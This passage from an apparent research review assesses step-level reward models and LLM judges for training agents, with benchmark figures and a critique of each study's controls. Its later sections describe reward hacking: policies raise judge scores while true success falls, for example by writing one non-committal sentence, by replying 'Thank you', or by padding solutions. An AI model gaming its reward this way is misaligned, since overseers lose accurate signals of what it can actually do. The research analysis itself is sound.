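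For conversations, Liu and colleagues used SOTOPIA, the simulation in which GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. On hard scenarios, the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are increases of about 2% and 7%, but the paper reports the differences of 0.14 and 0.48 points as improvements of 14% and 48%. The smaller increase is close to the variation between seeds, though iStar scored higher than GRPO in all eight comparisons, across two models, two partners and two sets of scenarios. All eight rely on GPT-4o's scores, so the agent may have become better at negotiating or may have learned what GPT-4o counts as success.

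Wang and colleagues used a prompted judge and trained it alongside the policy. The judge reads a step and votes three times, giving +1 or −1 each time. The reward for the step is the outcome of the attempt, also +1 or −1, plus the average vote. If the votes agree, a step judged good gets 2 in a successful attempt and 0 in a failed one, and a step judged bad gets 0 in a successful attempt and −2 in a failed one. They standardise these rewards across attempts at the same step number and never add up the scores of later steps, so the policy can't collect more reward by taking needless steps.

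Each vote earns the judge a reward equal to the vote times the reward for the step. Suppose the agent heats the mug but later fails, and two of the three votes call the heating a good step. The step's reward is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, so the two favourable votes get −2/3 each and the unfavourable vote gets +2/3. Because the average vote can never outweigh the outcome, training always pushes a divided judge towards the final result. Here, the judge becomes more likely to call heating the mug a mistake. Over many attempts this effect can average out, because heating the mug also occurs in successful attempts. The judge then becomes a predictor of success, much like a value model.

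On ALFWorld, the policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge 14 billion. On OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop software, copies of one vision-language model with 8 billion parameters served as policy and judge. The success rates were:

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | OSWorld, training categories | OSWorld, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
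| None | 39.0% | 44.9% | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Outcome rewards and a fixed judge | 51.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 19.8% |
| The same, with the judge also trained | 55.6% | 61.8% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| The same, with tasks also adapted | 60.2% | 63.6% | 52.1% | 21.3% |

The table has no row for outcome-only training, so it can't show what the judge added to outcome rewards. Wang and colleagues report that comparison only as learning curves, in which the combined reward did better on both tasks. The closest numerical evidence is from an ALFWorld test in which they varied the weight of the votes in the policy's reward. After 100 updates, success was 48.0% at a quarter of the usual weight, 54.1% at the usual weight and 53.3% at four times the usual weight. Raising the weight from a quarter to the usual level helped, and quadrupling it from there did no obvious harm over this short run.

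That result is surprising because the judge seemed poor. Before training, its verdicts on ALFWorld steps matched a stronger language model's only 47% of the time. Most of the early learning may have come from outcome rewards. The stronger model's labels may also have been unreliable, since no person checked them.

In the last row of the table, a language model also rewrote tasks that were too easy or too hard for the policy, guided by the judge's comments on failed steps. One rewritten spreadsheet task included hints about which menu to use, and the policy's success on it rose from zero to one attempt in eight. The gain in this row combines the effect of this second use of step judgements with the effect of training on new tasks.

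Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on their trained judge's scores alone, and report that it did better than a policy trained on outcome rewards. They suggest that such a judge could replace the hand-written scripts that check computer tasks. But the judge had itself learned from the results of those scripts, so the experiment shows only that a judge can learn what the scripts measure and turn it into a more useful training signal. It does not show whether the judge would work for software that no script had covered.

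Xi and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and on TextCraft, a crafting game. The learning curves were steadier and higher with their PRM than with other reward models. But the only reward for each attempt was the PRM's score at the final step. That score is trained to match the outcome, so the policy learned from a single estimate, at the end, of whether it had succeeded. The experiment therefore compares learned substitutes for the outcome reward. Despite the method's name, it doesn't test step-by-step rewards, and it has no baseline trained on the games' own record of success.

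Their larger results come from search, which leaves the policy unchanged. At each step, a program expands several partial attempts, scores the candidates and keeps the best. On WebShop, the widest search reached 76.0% with their PRM, 54.5% with a model trained to predict success but not progress, and 57.0% with a model trained to judge whole attempts. This is good evidence that the scores rank a fixed policy's actions well. As with Lightman and colleagues' PRM, it doesn't show how accurate the scores remain when a policy learns from them.

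Zhang describes another system, TARL, in which a language model judges each turn of an agent that uses software tools. Zhang reports that TARL improved task success by more than 6% over reinforcement learning baselines. TARL also adds mathematics problems to the training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the judge alone.

### Runs that got worse or barely improved

In one of Choudhury's runs, the PRM was trained on 10,000 rollouts. After 400 training steps, the policy's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's average score on validation tasks kept rising. A developer who could see only the scores would have thought the policy was still improving. Choudhury calls this *reward hacking*, which means that the policy has learned to do what the PRM scores highly, so the score rises while true success stalls or falls. He doesn't describe what the policy was doing, so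 it isn't clear whether it had found a particular trick or had drifted into situations where the scores meant little.

He tried to detect the problem with an ensemble of PRMs trained on different parts of the data. Diverging scores would have been a warning, but all the scores rose together. One likely reason is that all the training rollouts came from policies that did not yet behave in the new way, so none of the PRMs had trained on examples of it.

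Choudhury suspected that 10,000 rollouts were too few and set out to compare them with 70,000, but his curve for this failure comes from the smaller set. His other remedy is to start a new round with a PRM fitted to fresh rollouts. In the main experiment, success also levelled off within each round, which he attributes to the policy exploiting the PRM, and the new PRM allowed it to improve again. This works only if the new rollouts have reliable outcome labels. A developer with such labels can also measure success directly and stop training at the peak, which is easy in a text game but hard on live websites.

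A second run went wrong much earlier. The policy, which had learned from demonstrations, started with a 64% success rate and dropped to 32% before recovering. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the PRM's scores, again with 10,000 rollouts. When he mixed in advantages estimated from an existing policy of moderate ability, the success rate rose steadily to 82%. But those estimates used 70,000 additional rollouts, so the extra data may explain as much of the improvement as the mixing does.

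Accurate step rewards can also add little to outcome rewards. VisualSokoban has built-in step rewards, written by the game's developer: +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step. When Liu and colleagues used these in place of iStar's scores, success was 87.5%, a gain of 1.6 points over outcome rewards alone, compared with 7.1 points for iStar. These were single runs, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. The game's rewards contain no errors in the ordinary sense, but most moves get −0.1 whether they help or trap a box against a wall. To be useful, a step reward must also distinguish good moves from bad ones in the situations where the policy still makes mistakes.

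Scoring individual tokens was less useful than scoring whole steps, reaching 82.0% on WebShop in the same set of single runs, about 7 points lower. PRIME, a separate method based on token scores, averaged 81.5% over three seeds, only slightly above GRPO's 80.1%. It learned quickly at first, then stalled and fluctuated sharply.

In Wang and colleagues' OSWorld experiment, training the judge made almost no difference to the policy's success on kinds of computer tasks it had not trained on. The policy succeeded on 19.8% of the 139 test tasks with the fixed judge and 20.0% with the trained one, a difference of less than one task. The judge itself improved modestly on both of the paper's measures. Its agreement with a stronger model rose from 86.0% to 88.7%, and its accuracy at predicting outcomes rose from 55.2% to 57.6%. On ALFWorld, the corresponding gain in the policy's success in unfamiliar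 rooms was 2.5 points, or three to four games.

Search can also magnify a scorer's errors. Xi and colleagues tested a model with half a billion parameters on WebShop, using a scorer that had learned to judge finished attempts. Success fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search widened from four candidates per step to 64. Without search, the same model reached 30.5% after learning to copy demonstrations. Applying the scorer to unfinished attempts was a harsh test, but a wider search also gave the program more chances to find an action that the scorer overrated.

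These setbacks are milder than the collapses that Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues reported in mathematics. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues combined step scores with an outcome reward and did not sum the step scores over an attempt. Choudhury observes that many mathematics studies found only small gains from using a PRM instead of outcome rewards. He thinks agents benefit more because their tasks are long and outcomes are hard to obtain.

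Outcome rewards can also fail. Zhang describes a study called RAGEN, in which agents trained with GRPO fell into an "echo trap" and kept repeating the same action. A proposed explanation is that a single noisy reward for the whole attempt doesn't separate useful exploration from repetition. The behavior resembles that of the wandering agent in the mug task, but the RAGEN agents learned to repeat themselves even though they received no step scores.

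### What the comparisons held equal

| Experiment | Policy and task | Closest comparison | What else differed | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury, AgentPRM | 3 billion parameters; ALFWorld | The same policy before training | All of the practice and computing time | Not reported |
| Choudhury, InversePRM | 3 billion; ALFWorld | Copying the same demonstrations | Practice in the game | Not reported |
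| Liu and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion; WebShop, VisualSokoban, SOTOPIA | Outcome-only training | A second language model, trained alongside | Three seeds; one for the ablations |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion; ALFWorld, OSWorld | Outcome-only training, shown as curves | Three judgements per step | Three evaluation runs; repeated training not reported |
| Xi and colleagues | 3 billion; BabyAI, TextCraft | Other reward models | How each reward model was trained | Not reported |

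Only Liu and colleagues give numbers for outcome-only training under matched conditions with several seeds. Even their comparison doesn't equalize computing time, because iStar trains and runs a second model. They report that iStar took 105 updates to reach outcome-only training's final WebShop score, and call this roughly a twofold improvement in efficiency. If the second model doubled the computing time per update, that gain would disappear. iStar would still have the higher final success rate, unless outcome-only training could also reach it with more computing time, which they didn't test.

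Wang and colleagues' judge requires more computation. Each update on OSWorld uses 12 tasks, with eight attempts per task and up to 30 steps per attempt. With three votes per step, the judge makes up to 8,640 judgements per update, while outcome-only training needs none. A fair comparison would give outcome-only training the same computing time for additional rollouts. On ALFWorld, the judge was also twice the size of the policy, so some of the gain may come from transferring the larger model's knowledge of households to the policy.

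Some methods reduce training effort without the extra computation of running a judge. According to Zhang, CARL matched its baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates by training only on steps where the policy was uncertain. Researchers should compare methods that learn faster with step scores against methods like CARL as well as plain GRPO.

The starting policy can matter more than the reward. Choudhury's model began at 64.9% in unfamiliar rooms because it had already learned to imitate demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' larger model began at 44.9% and reached 63.6% after training, even though it was allowed 60 actions and Choudhury's only 30. The two studies also used different prompts and model families, so their results don't show which reward is better. Zhang rejects ranking results from different papers for this reason. He thinks a valid comparison needs the same base model, data, optimiser,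 rollout budget, task version and outcome checker, with only the method of credit assignment changed.

The choice of test tasks and checkpoints can make a method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues trained on 230 OSWorld tasks and evaluated on 230 tasks from the same categories, apparently the same tasks. Their results on new categories are therefore a better guide, and there the full system gained 5.2 points, compared with 11.7 on the 230 test tasks. Liu and colleagues report the best validation result from each WebShop and VisualSokoban run. They do this for every method they trained, but it still favours methods whose results fluctuate. A policy that collapsed after its peak would keep its peak score, so a run like the one in which Choudhury's policy fell from 82% to 70% would be reported as 82%.

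Single runs can also exaggerate a method's advantage. In the one-seed ablation, iStar beat RLOO on WebShop by 12.5 points, but over three seeds the difference was 9.1. The paper's text gives a gain of 6.3 points for another single-seed comparison of the two methods. All three figures favour iStar, but the largest is about twice the smallest. Repeated training is uncommon in the field. In a sample of 42 papers on credit assignment, Zhang found evidence of it in nine of the 27 that involved agents and in one of the 15 on reasoning. The sample wasn't random, and repeated runs are uncommon partly because agent training is expensive.

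None of these experiments involved a robot, and all used fairly short tasks. WebShop attempts in Xi and colleagues' set-up last at most six turns, and even the computer tasks stopped at 30 steps during training. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say realistic attempts by agents that operate graphical interfaces take 50 to 200 steps. Outcome rewards should be less informative in attempts that long, which would make step scores more valuable, but the risk of exploitable errors may also grow.

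## How accurately language models judge recorded steps

Many things besides the quality of the judge affect the result of a training run, but researchers can measure the judge's quality separately on a fixed set of recorded attempts. People label each step, a language model labels the same steps without seeing their answers, and a program counts how often the two agree. No policy is being trained, so repeating the test with many judges takes little compute. But the agreement rate also depends on what the labels mean and how common each label is.

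### AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind for agents that use software tools. It contains 1,000 trajectories, with 8,509 steps in total, from running five language models on 200 tasks. The tasks come from four existing collections: HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several articles), GAIA (research questions that need web searches), BFCL (instructions to carry out with software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations with rules to follow).

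A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error page. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, which includes misreading a result, inventing evidence, or repeating a failed action without a real change.

Under another rule, every step that depends on an earlier wrong step also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. If an agent picks up a bowl instead of a mug, then heating the bowl and putting it in the cabinet both get −1. This settles disagreements about how to label sensible actions based on a false belief. However, the labels differ from advantages, which compare an action with the policy's average action in the same situation. If the policy nearly always heats whatever it is holding, heating the bowl has an advantage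 close to zero, but it gets the same −1 as picking up the bowl.

Two people with computer science training labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.767, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, which may have made them agree more often. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions, it matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. A judge that matches 84 to 89% of the labels therefore agrees with them about as often as another person would.

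The labels also show that an outcome reward scores many individual steps incorrectly. In failed attempts, 64.3% of steps in BFCL and 27.1% in GAIA were correct. In successful GAIA attempts, 12.4% of steps were wrong.

Fan and colleagues published tests of 20 judges in March 2026. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before answering. A trajectory counts towards the last column if the judge and the annotators agree on which step is the first error, or agree that there is no error.

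| Judge | Step labels matched | First error matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking (best open model of those tested) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

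Based on the published averages, about 63% of all steps have the label +1, 32% have −1 and 5% have 0. A program that labelled every step +1 would therefore match about 63% of the labels. Eight of the 20 judges scored below this baseline.

Finding the first error is harder than matching labels, partly because the labeling rule carries errors forward. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 6 of 16 and never recovers. A judge that notices the mistake only at step 9 still matches 13 of the 16 labels, or 81%, but misses the first error. In training, this judge would reward the mistake and punish some of its consequences. On the longest quarter of trajectories, the share of labels matched fell by 4 to 13 percentage points depending on the judge, and the share of first errors matched fell by 11 to 22 points.

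Fan and colleagues examined the errors of the best closed judge and the best open one. Both gave +1 too often, and the open model scored lower mainly because it did so more.

Both judges were least accurate on exploratory steps, which have the label 0, and often labeled them +1 instead. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of a search often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses the page it found. But the judge has instructions to consider only what the agent knew at the time. Only about 5% of steps have this label, so these errors barely lower the overall score. They could matter much more in a task that consists mainly of searching, like the hunt for the mug.

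*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) trained small judges by rewarding them only for a correct final verdict on an attempt. Their accuracy at finding the first error on this test rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, less than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that an agent may fail by omitting a necessary action or gathering too little evidence, in which case no single recorded step is clearly wrong.

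### Choosing between two actions

In a simpler test, the judge picks the better of two possible next actions. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) assembled 984 such pairs from four collections of tool-using tasks. For some pairs, they followed a reference solution up to a certain step and had a model propose a different action there. For others, they let a model attempt the whole task, kept the failed attempts, and had another model find the first wrong action and suggest a correction.

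Guessing would score 50% on this benchmark. In January 2026, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 75.1% and GPT-5 scored 74.4%, while the open general models ranged from 43.4% to 63.0%. PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%, so their training helped very little here. Reinforcement learning on part of the benchmark's data raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 49.4% to 78.6%. The model also improved on the two collections it had not trained on, from 63.5% to 84.7% and from 66.2% to 73.3%, although Claude 4.5 Haiku still scored higher on both.

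On the BFCL pairs, all three commercial models scored between 40.8% and 45.9%, worse than guessing. In one example, the user asks the agent to copy files into another folder. The wrong action copies them directly, while the right one first changes the working directory, because this copy command only accepts local names. The direct action would work with an ordinary copy command, so a judge could easily prefer it. If many pairs are like this, the judges' errors are systematic, and a policy could learn to take the actions they wrongly prefer.

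Faulty labels may also explain part of this result. Three language models checked each pair, and the team kept the pairs on which all three agreed, with people reviewing some of the disputed ones. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were among the checkers, yet they later chose the action labeled "wrong" in more than half of the BFCL pairs. The checking question may have revealed which action was supposed to be better, making the models more likely to agree. People agreed with the models' checks on 96 of 100 sampled pairs, but that sample covered the whole benchmark, not just BFCL.

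### Judging clicks and keystrokes

For *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people marked each of the 5,634 steps in agents' attempts at 278 computer-screen tasks as correct or incorrect. Only about 500 steps were incorrect. The best judge in July 2026, which combined DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, flagged 43.0% of the incorrect steps (its recall), and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were incorrect (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 45.7.

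The judge's accuracy is much higher than its F1 score. With 500 errors, those figures imply about 285 missed errors and 226 false alarms, so the judge labelled about 91% of steps correctly. Wan and colleagues report F1 because a program that called every step correct would also reach 91% accuracy. They deliberately chose difficult tasks, keeping those where their own judge found little clear evidence of success or failure, so a typical set of attempts should be easier to judge.

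F1 can also be misleading. A small judge in *trajectory-judge* (September 2026) had an F1 of 0.852 even though it reported a fault in every faultless trajectory. Most of the test trajectories evidently contained faults, so a judge that always reported one would usually be right.

In May 2026, Bu, Liu and colleagues reported much higher agreement for two judges of single steps in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. The first matched people on 88.7% of 200 steps and the second on 90.6%, but both answered narrower questions. The first judge decides whether a proposed action is a reasonable plan, and the second compares the screens before and after an action to check that it had the intended effect. A click can do what the agent intended and still be useless for the task, so the second judge could be accurate and still help little with credit assignment.

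Newer models are not necessarily better at finding where an attempt went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026) tested models on trajectories with a deliberately inserted error, so the correct step was known. Claude Sonnet 5 named that step in 57.2% of them and the older GPT-4.1 in 58.8%. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 133 wrong answers, 105 named a step after the error, and both models' late answers were typically 8 steps late. When the models also had to give the type of error and a reason, accuracy fell to about 51% for both.

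### Verdicts on whole attempts

In most tests with models released since mid-2026, the model judges only whether the whole attempt succeeded. The accuracy of these verdicts also matters for step scores, because some methods use them in place of a true outcome reward. Fan and colleagues found that judges that were better at predicting final success tended to be better at labelling steps, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 models they tested.

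For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 attempts at web tasks. When two people labelled the same attempt, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time. The most precise of 12 language-model judges in April 2025 was based on GPT-4o, and about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed (69.8% precision). The tasks' own hand-written checks were more precise, at 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successful attempts.

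The judges also had to spot agents that were repeating themselves, as the wandering agent does in the mug task. A judge based on GPT-4o mini identified 59.1% of the repetitive attempts without seeing the final page, but only 16.8% when given a screenshot and a structured text version of that page. The extra evidence about the result evidently led the judge to give less weight to the steps before it.

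*To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these attempts. GPT-5.6 with reasoning had a precision of 81.8%, which is probably a real improvement on the 2025 results, although the subset is different. The paper also tested Kev-4B, a small and cheap decision model. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, Kev-4B scores the successful one higher about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6. But when the researchers made Kev-4B strict enough to match GPT-5.6's precision, it accepted only 29.3% of successful attempts. Judges that rank attempts almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how many good attempts a policy would get credit for.

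*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), the broadest comparison of these judges, tested 27 of them on 1,019 computer-use attempts labelled by humans. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%. On 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the human annotators had disagreed, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, no better than if it had rejected every attempt. Overall, the judges wrongly accepted three failed attempts for every successful one they wrongly rejected. Their most common error was to accept an unfinished task as finished.

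Repeating or combining verdicts helped little. Rerunning a judge on the same attempt, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts. A majority vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best of them, because strong judges tend to misjudge the same attempts.

Judges make some of their errors because they lack evidence. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) found that judges allowed to search the web or inspect the final state of the environment had an average F1 of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than judges that could only read the record.

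Bu and colleagues compared two systems that judge whole attempts, using 500 computer tasks. ZeroGUI takes a vote among several verdicts. WebJudge lists the milestones a task requires, summarises what each action changed, and decides from those. ZeroGUI's verdicts matched people's on 76.6% of attempts, and WebJudge's on 90.0%. Both figures may be inflated because people checked the systems' verdicts rather than labelling the attempts from scratch.

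The published F1 scores suggest that ZeroGUI errs mainly by accepting failed attempts and WebJudge by rejecting successful ones. If F1 treats success as the positive class, the figures fit only if between 116 and 135 of the 500 attempts succeeded, and ZeroGUI correctly accepted 116 of those and WebJudge 85. ZeroGUI then accepted at least 27% of failed attempts and rejected at most 14% of successful ones, while WebJudge accepted at most 5% of failed attempts and rejected at least 27% of successful ones. Failures were so common that rejecting every attempt would have been at least 73% accurate. This favors the stricter judge, so WebJudge looks far better on accuracy.

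By October 2026, language models were about as accurate as hand-written checks on some web tasks. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a language model judge agreed with people on 92.2% of outcomes, and task-specific checking programs agreed with people on 88.9%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

### A judge tuned on 15 examples

Developers often adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with a small set of human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how this can mislead them. The judge in that paper rated code quality from 1 to 5. After its instructions were tuned on 15 code directories, it gave exactly the same score as the human engineers on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched 51.9% of scores on the full set of 54.

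The full set includes the 15 directories used for tuning. If the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But people had scored only those 15. Another language model, adjusted until it was within 0.3 points of the human scores on average, had scored the rest. Part of the drop may come from differences between the two sets of labels, so the case doesn't measure how much accuracy against human judgement was lost. It also concerns finished code rather than an agent's steps. Still, anyone who tunes a step judge on a few dozen labelled attempts runs the same risk, and needs to keep some human labels out of the tuning to detect it.

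Four rounds of rewriting the scoring rules did not improve the judge's agreement on the full set. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, rather than after, raised agreement from 23 directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%).

### Comparing these scores with what training seems to need

Accuracy depends heavily on how common good steps are, so J (the share of good cases accepted minus the share of bad cases accepted, from the section on reward errors) is a fairer way to compare judges. The table gives J for several of these judges and for two from *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which tested open models on important good and bad actions in computer tasks.

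| Judge | What it judged | Bad cases accepted | Good cases rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, October 2026 | Important actions | 67% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking, October 2026 | Important actions | 20% | 37% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, July 2026 | Every step, difficult tasks | 57% | 4% | 0.39 |
| ZeroGUI, May 2026 | Whole attempts | 27–30% | 0–14% | 0.59–0.70 |
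| WebJudge, May 2026 | Whole attempts | 0–5% | 27–37% | 0.63–0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | Whole attempts | 11% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | Whole attempts, hard cases | 30% | 30% | 0.40 |

ZeroGUI and WebJudge are nearly equal on this measure, although their accuracy differs by 13 points. WebJudge's errors are probably safer for training, because a policy can't exploit a judge by having its good attempts rejected.

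Every J in the table is positive, so training on any of these judges should help if their errors were random. The experiments with VerifyBench suggested a stricter requirement, since judges with at most 81% accuracy made policies worse and those with at least 92% improved them. The best score on AgentProcessBench, 81.6%, is close to the lower figure, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The VerifyBench judges compared final answers in mathematics with correct answers, while AgentProcessBench has three labels and no answer key. Even a second human annotator matched only 84 to 89% of its labels, which is below 92%. Sun and colleagues describe about 90% accuracy as a common working standard for training rewards, but that standard applies to whole attempts rather than single steps.

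Wan and colleagues' training results are also evidence against a fixed threshold. Their 9-billion-parameter judge, SeekJudge-9B, reached an F1 of only 38.0 on incorrect steps. Yet averaged over six experiments, policies trained on its rewards had a test success rate 3.3 percentage points higher than policies trained on the tasks' rule-based checks (standard error about 1.2 points). For one type of task, adding the step scores to the judge's overall score raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8%. The step scores entered the reward only as an average for each attempt, so errors on individual steps could partly cancel out.

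Tests on recorded steps are a more direct guide to how well a model chooses among finished attempts or candidate actions, because the policy that produces them does not change. In Fan and colleagues' experiment on GAIA, judges picked the best of eight attempts at each task. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking used step labels as well as its overall verdict on each attempt, the success rate rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. The percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, which would make this a gain of four tasks. Without the rule that carries errors forward, success fell to 50.9%. Li and colleagues found that models with higher scores on ToolPRMBench were better at choosing among eight candidates, while models that scored below 50% often made the agent worse.

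Error rates measured on recorded steps may not hold during training, because the policy changes in response to the judge. The policies that produced these recordings had not been trained to score well with the judges under test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (November 2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so developers generally can't assume the same rates for another agent. Nor can they generally assume the same rates for a policy after a thousand updates.

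A judge can score well on recorded steps and still make an error that an agent could exploit, although a low score is good evidence that the judge is weak. In the earlier example, the false announcements that eventually took over began as only 1% of steps. In a test the size of AgentProcessBench, that would be about 85 steps, and accepting all of them would lower a judge's score by only one percentage point.

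In tests by Sun and colleagues, the judges relied mainly on text that the agent writes itself, which suggests that such errors might lie there. Removing the agent's written reasoning and its list of actions from the record changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw, or how many, changed only 5 to 7%, no more than running the same judge twice did. Training can change the agent's text far more easily than it can change what is on the screen.

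## Training runs in which the policy learned to please the judge

A policy rewarded with a judge's scores starts to adapt to the judge. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics and factual questions, where researchers know the right answers and can compare true accuracy with the score throughout training. Developers of larger systems have also reported this behavior in their models, but usually in a paragraph or two and without a comparison run. There is less evidence about interactive agents. In one of the few cases with published numbers, the success rate of Choudhury's household agent fell from 82% to 70% while its PRM's scores kept rising.

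### Step scores as the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. They used GRPO, with a PRM's scores as the only reward. They counted correct answers but gave no extra reward for them.

One of the PRMs, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success at each step, so the reward for a solution was the score of its last step. This reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 during training, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

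The other PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was set to the lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it can't be wrong. Cheng and colleagues also rewarded the lowest step score, and their policy ended up replying "Thank you".

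The policy stopped making claims when it was trained with the Qwen PRM, which was the better of the two at catching false ones. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into recorded solutions, the Qwen PRM's scores fell by 0.78 on average, while the scores of a larger version of the Skywork PRM fell by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's scores by only 0.07, which helps explain why it gave full marks to a sentence that would suit any problem.

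The PRMs explain only part of the low accuracy, because a policy this small can solve very few AIME problems to begin with. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run with rewards for correct answers, so their runs don't show whether a better reward would have taught this policy to solve the problems. They do show that a score can climb almost to its maximum without any real progress. Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that the reward itself can be at fault. Their policies could already solve a fair share of easier problems, and adding up step scores made both of them worse.

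Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the Skywork policy's gain was a matter of style. They took its solutions to new problems, from AIME 2025, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the policy after training | 0.641 |
| From the policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

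Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the solutions lowered the score to 0.472, which removed 0.169, or 43%, of the gain, so that part depended on the exact wording. The remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero in training. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed, and rewording them leaves them elaborate.

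The test did not reword the untrained policy's solutions as a control, and rewording might lower any solution's score. However, when Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary recorded solutions, the larger Skywork PRM's scores fell by only 0.02 on average, so this probably explains little of the 0.169. Tests on recorded solutions can also miss a PRM's sensitivity to style. Style seemed to have almost no effect on the scores of those solutions, yet a policy trained on a PRM from the same family still learned wording that raised its score.

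### Changing a solution's form but not its correctness

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses without training a policy. They collected 4,687 mathematical solutions, about half with a deliberate error, and altered them by adding steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones, reordering steps that did not depend on each other, or inserting phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". None of these changes makes a wrong solution right, so a PRM that measures correctness should give about the same score as before.

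The table shows how often the score rose by more than 10% of its original value. The first column of figures gives the correlation between each PRM's scores and correctness before any changes, where 1 is a perfect match.

| PRM | Correlation with correctness | Added restatements | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
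| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

RLHFlow's scores hardly changed, but they were already only weakly related to correctness. Confident phrases had the smallest effect on the other four reward models, which is mildly reassuring because an obvious worry is that a judge might favor confident writing.

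These percentages make the problem look somewhat larger than it is. They count a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 the same as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the average changes were small. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 when the solutions contained restatements. But a policy can still learn to pad its solutions when the average doesn't rise, because GRPO reinforces whichever attempts scored well, which can include those that padding helped.

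Whether padding pays also depends on how a program combines the step scores. Shihab and colleagues analyse averaging. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of r_new changes the overall score by

m / (k + m) × (r_new − r)

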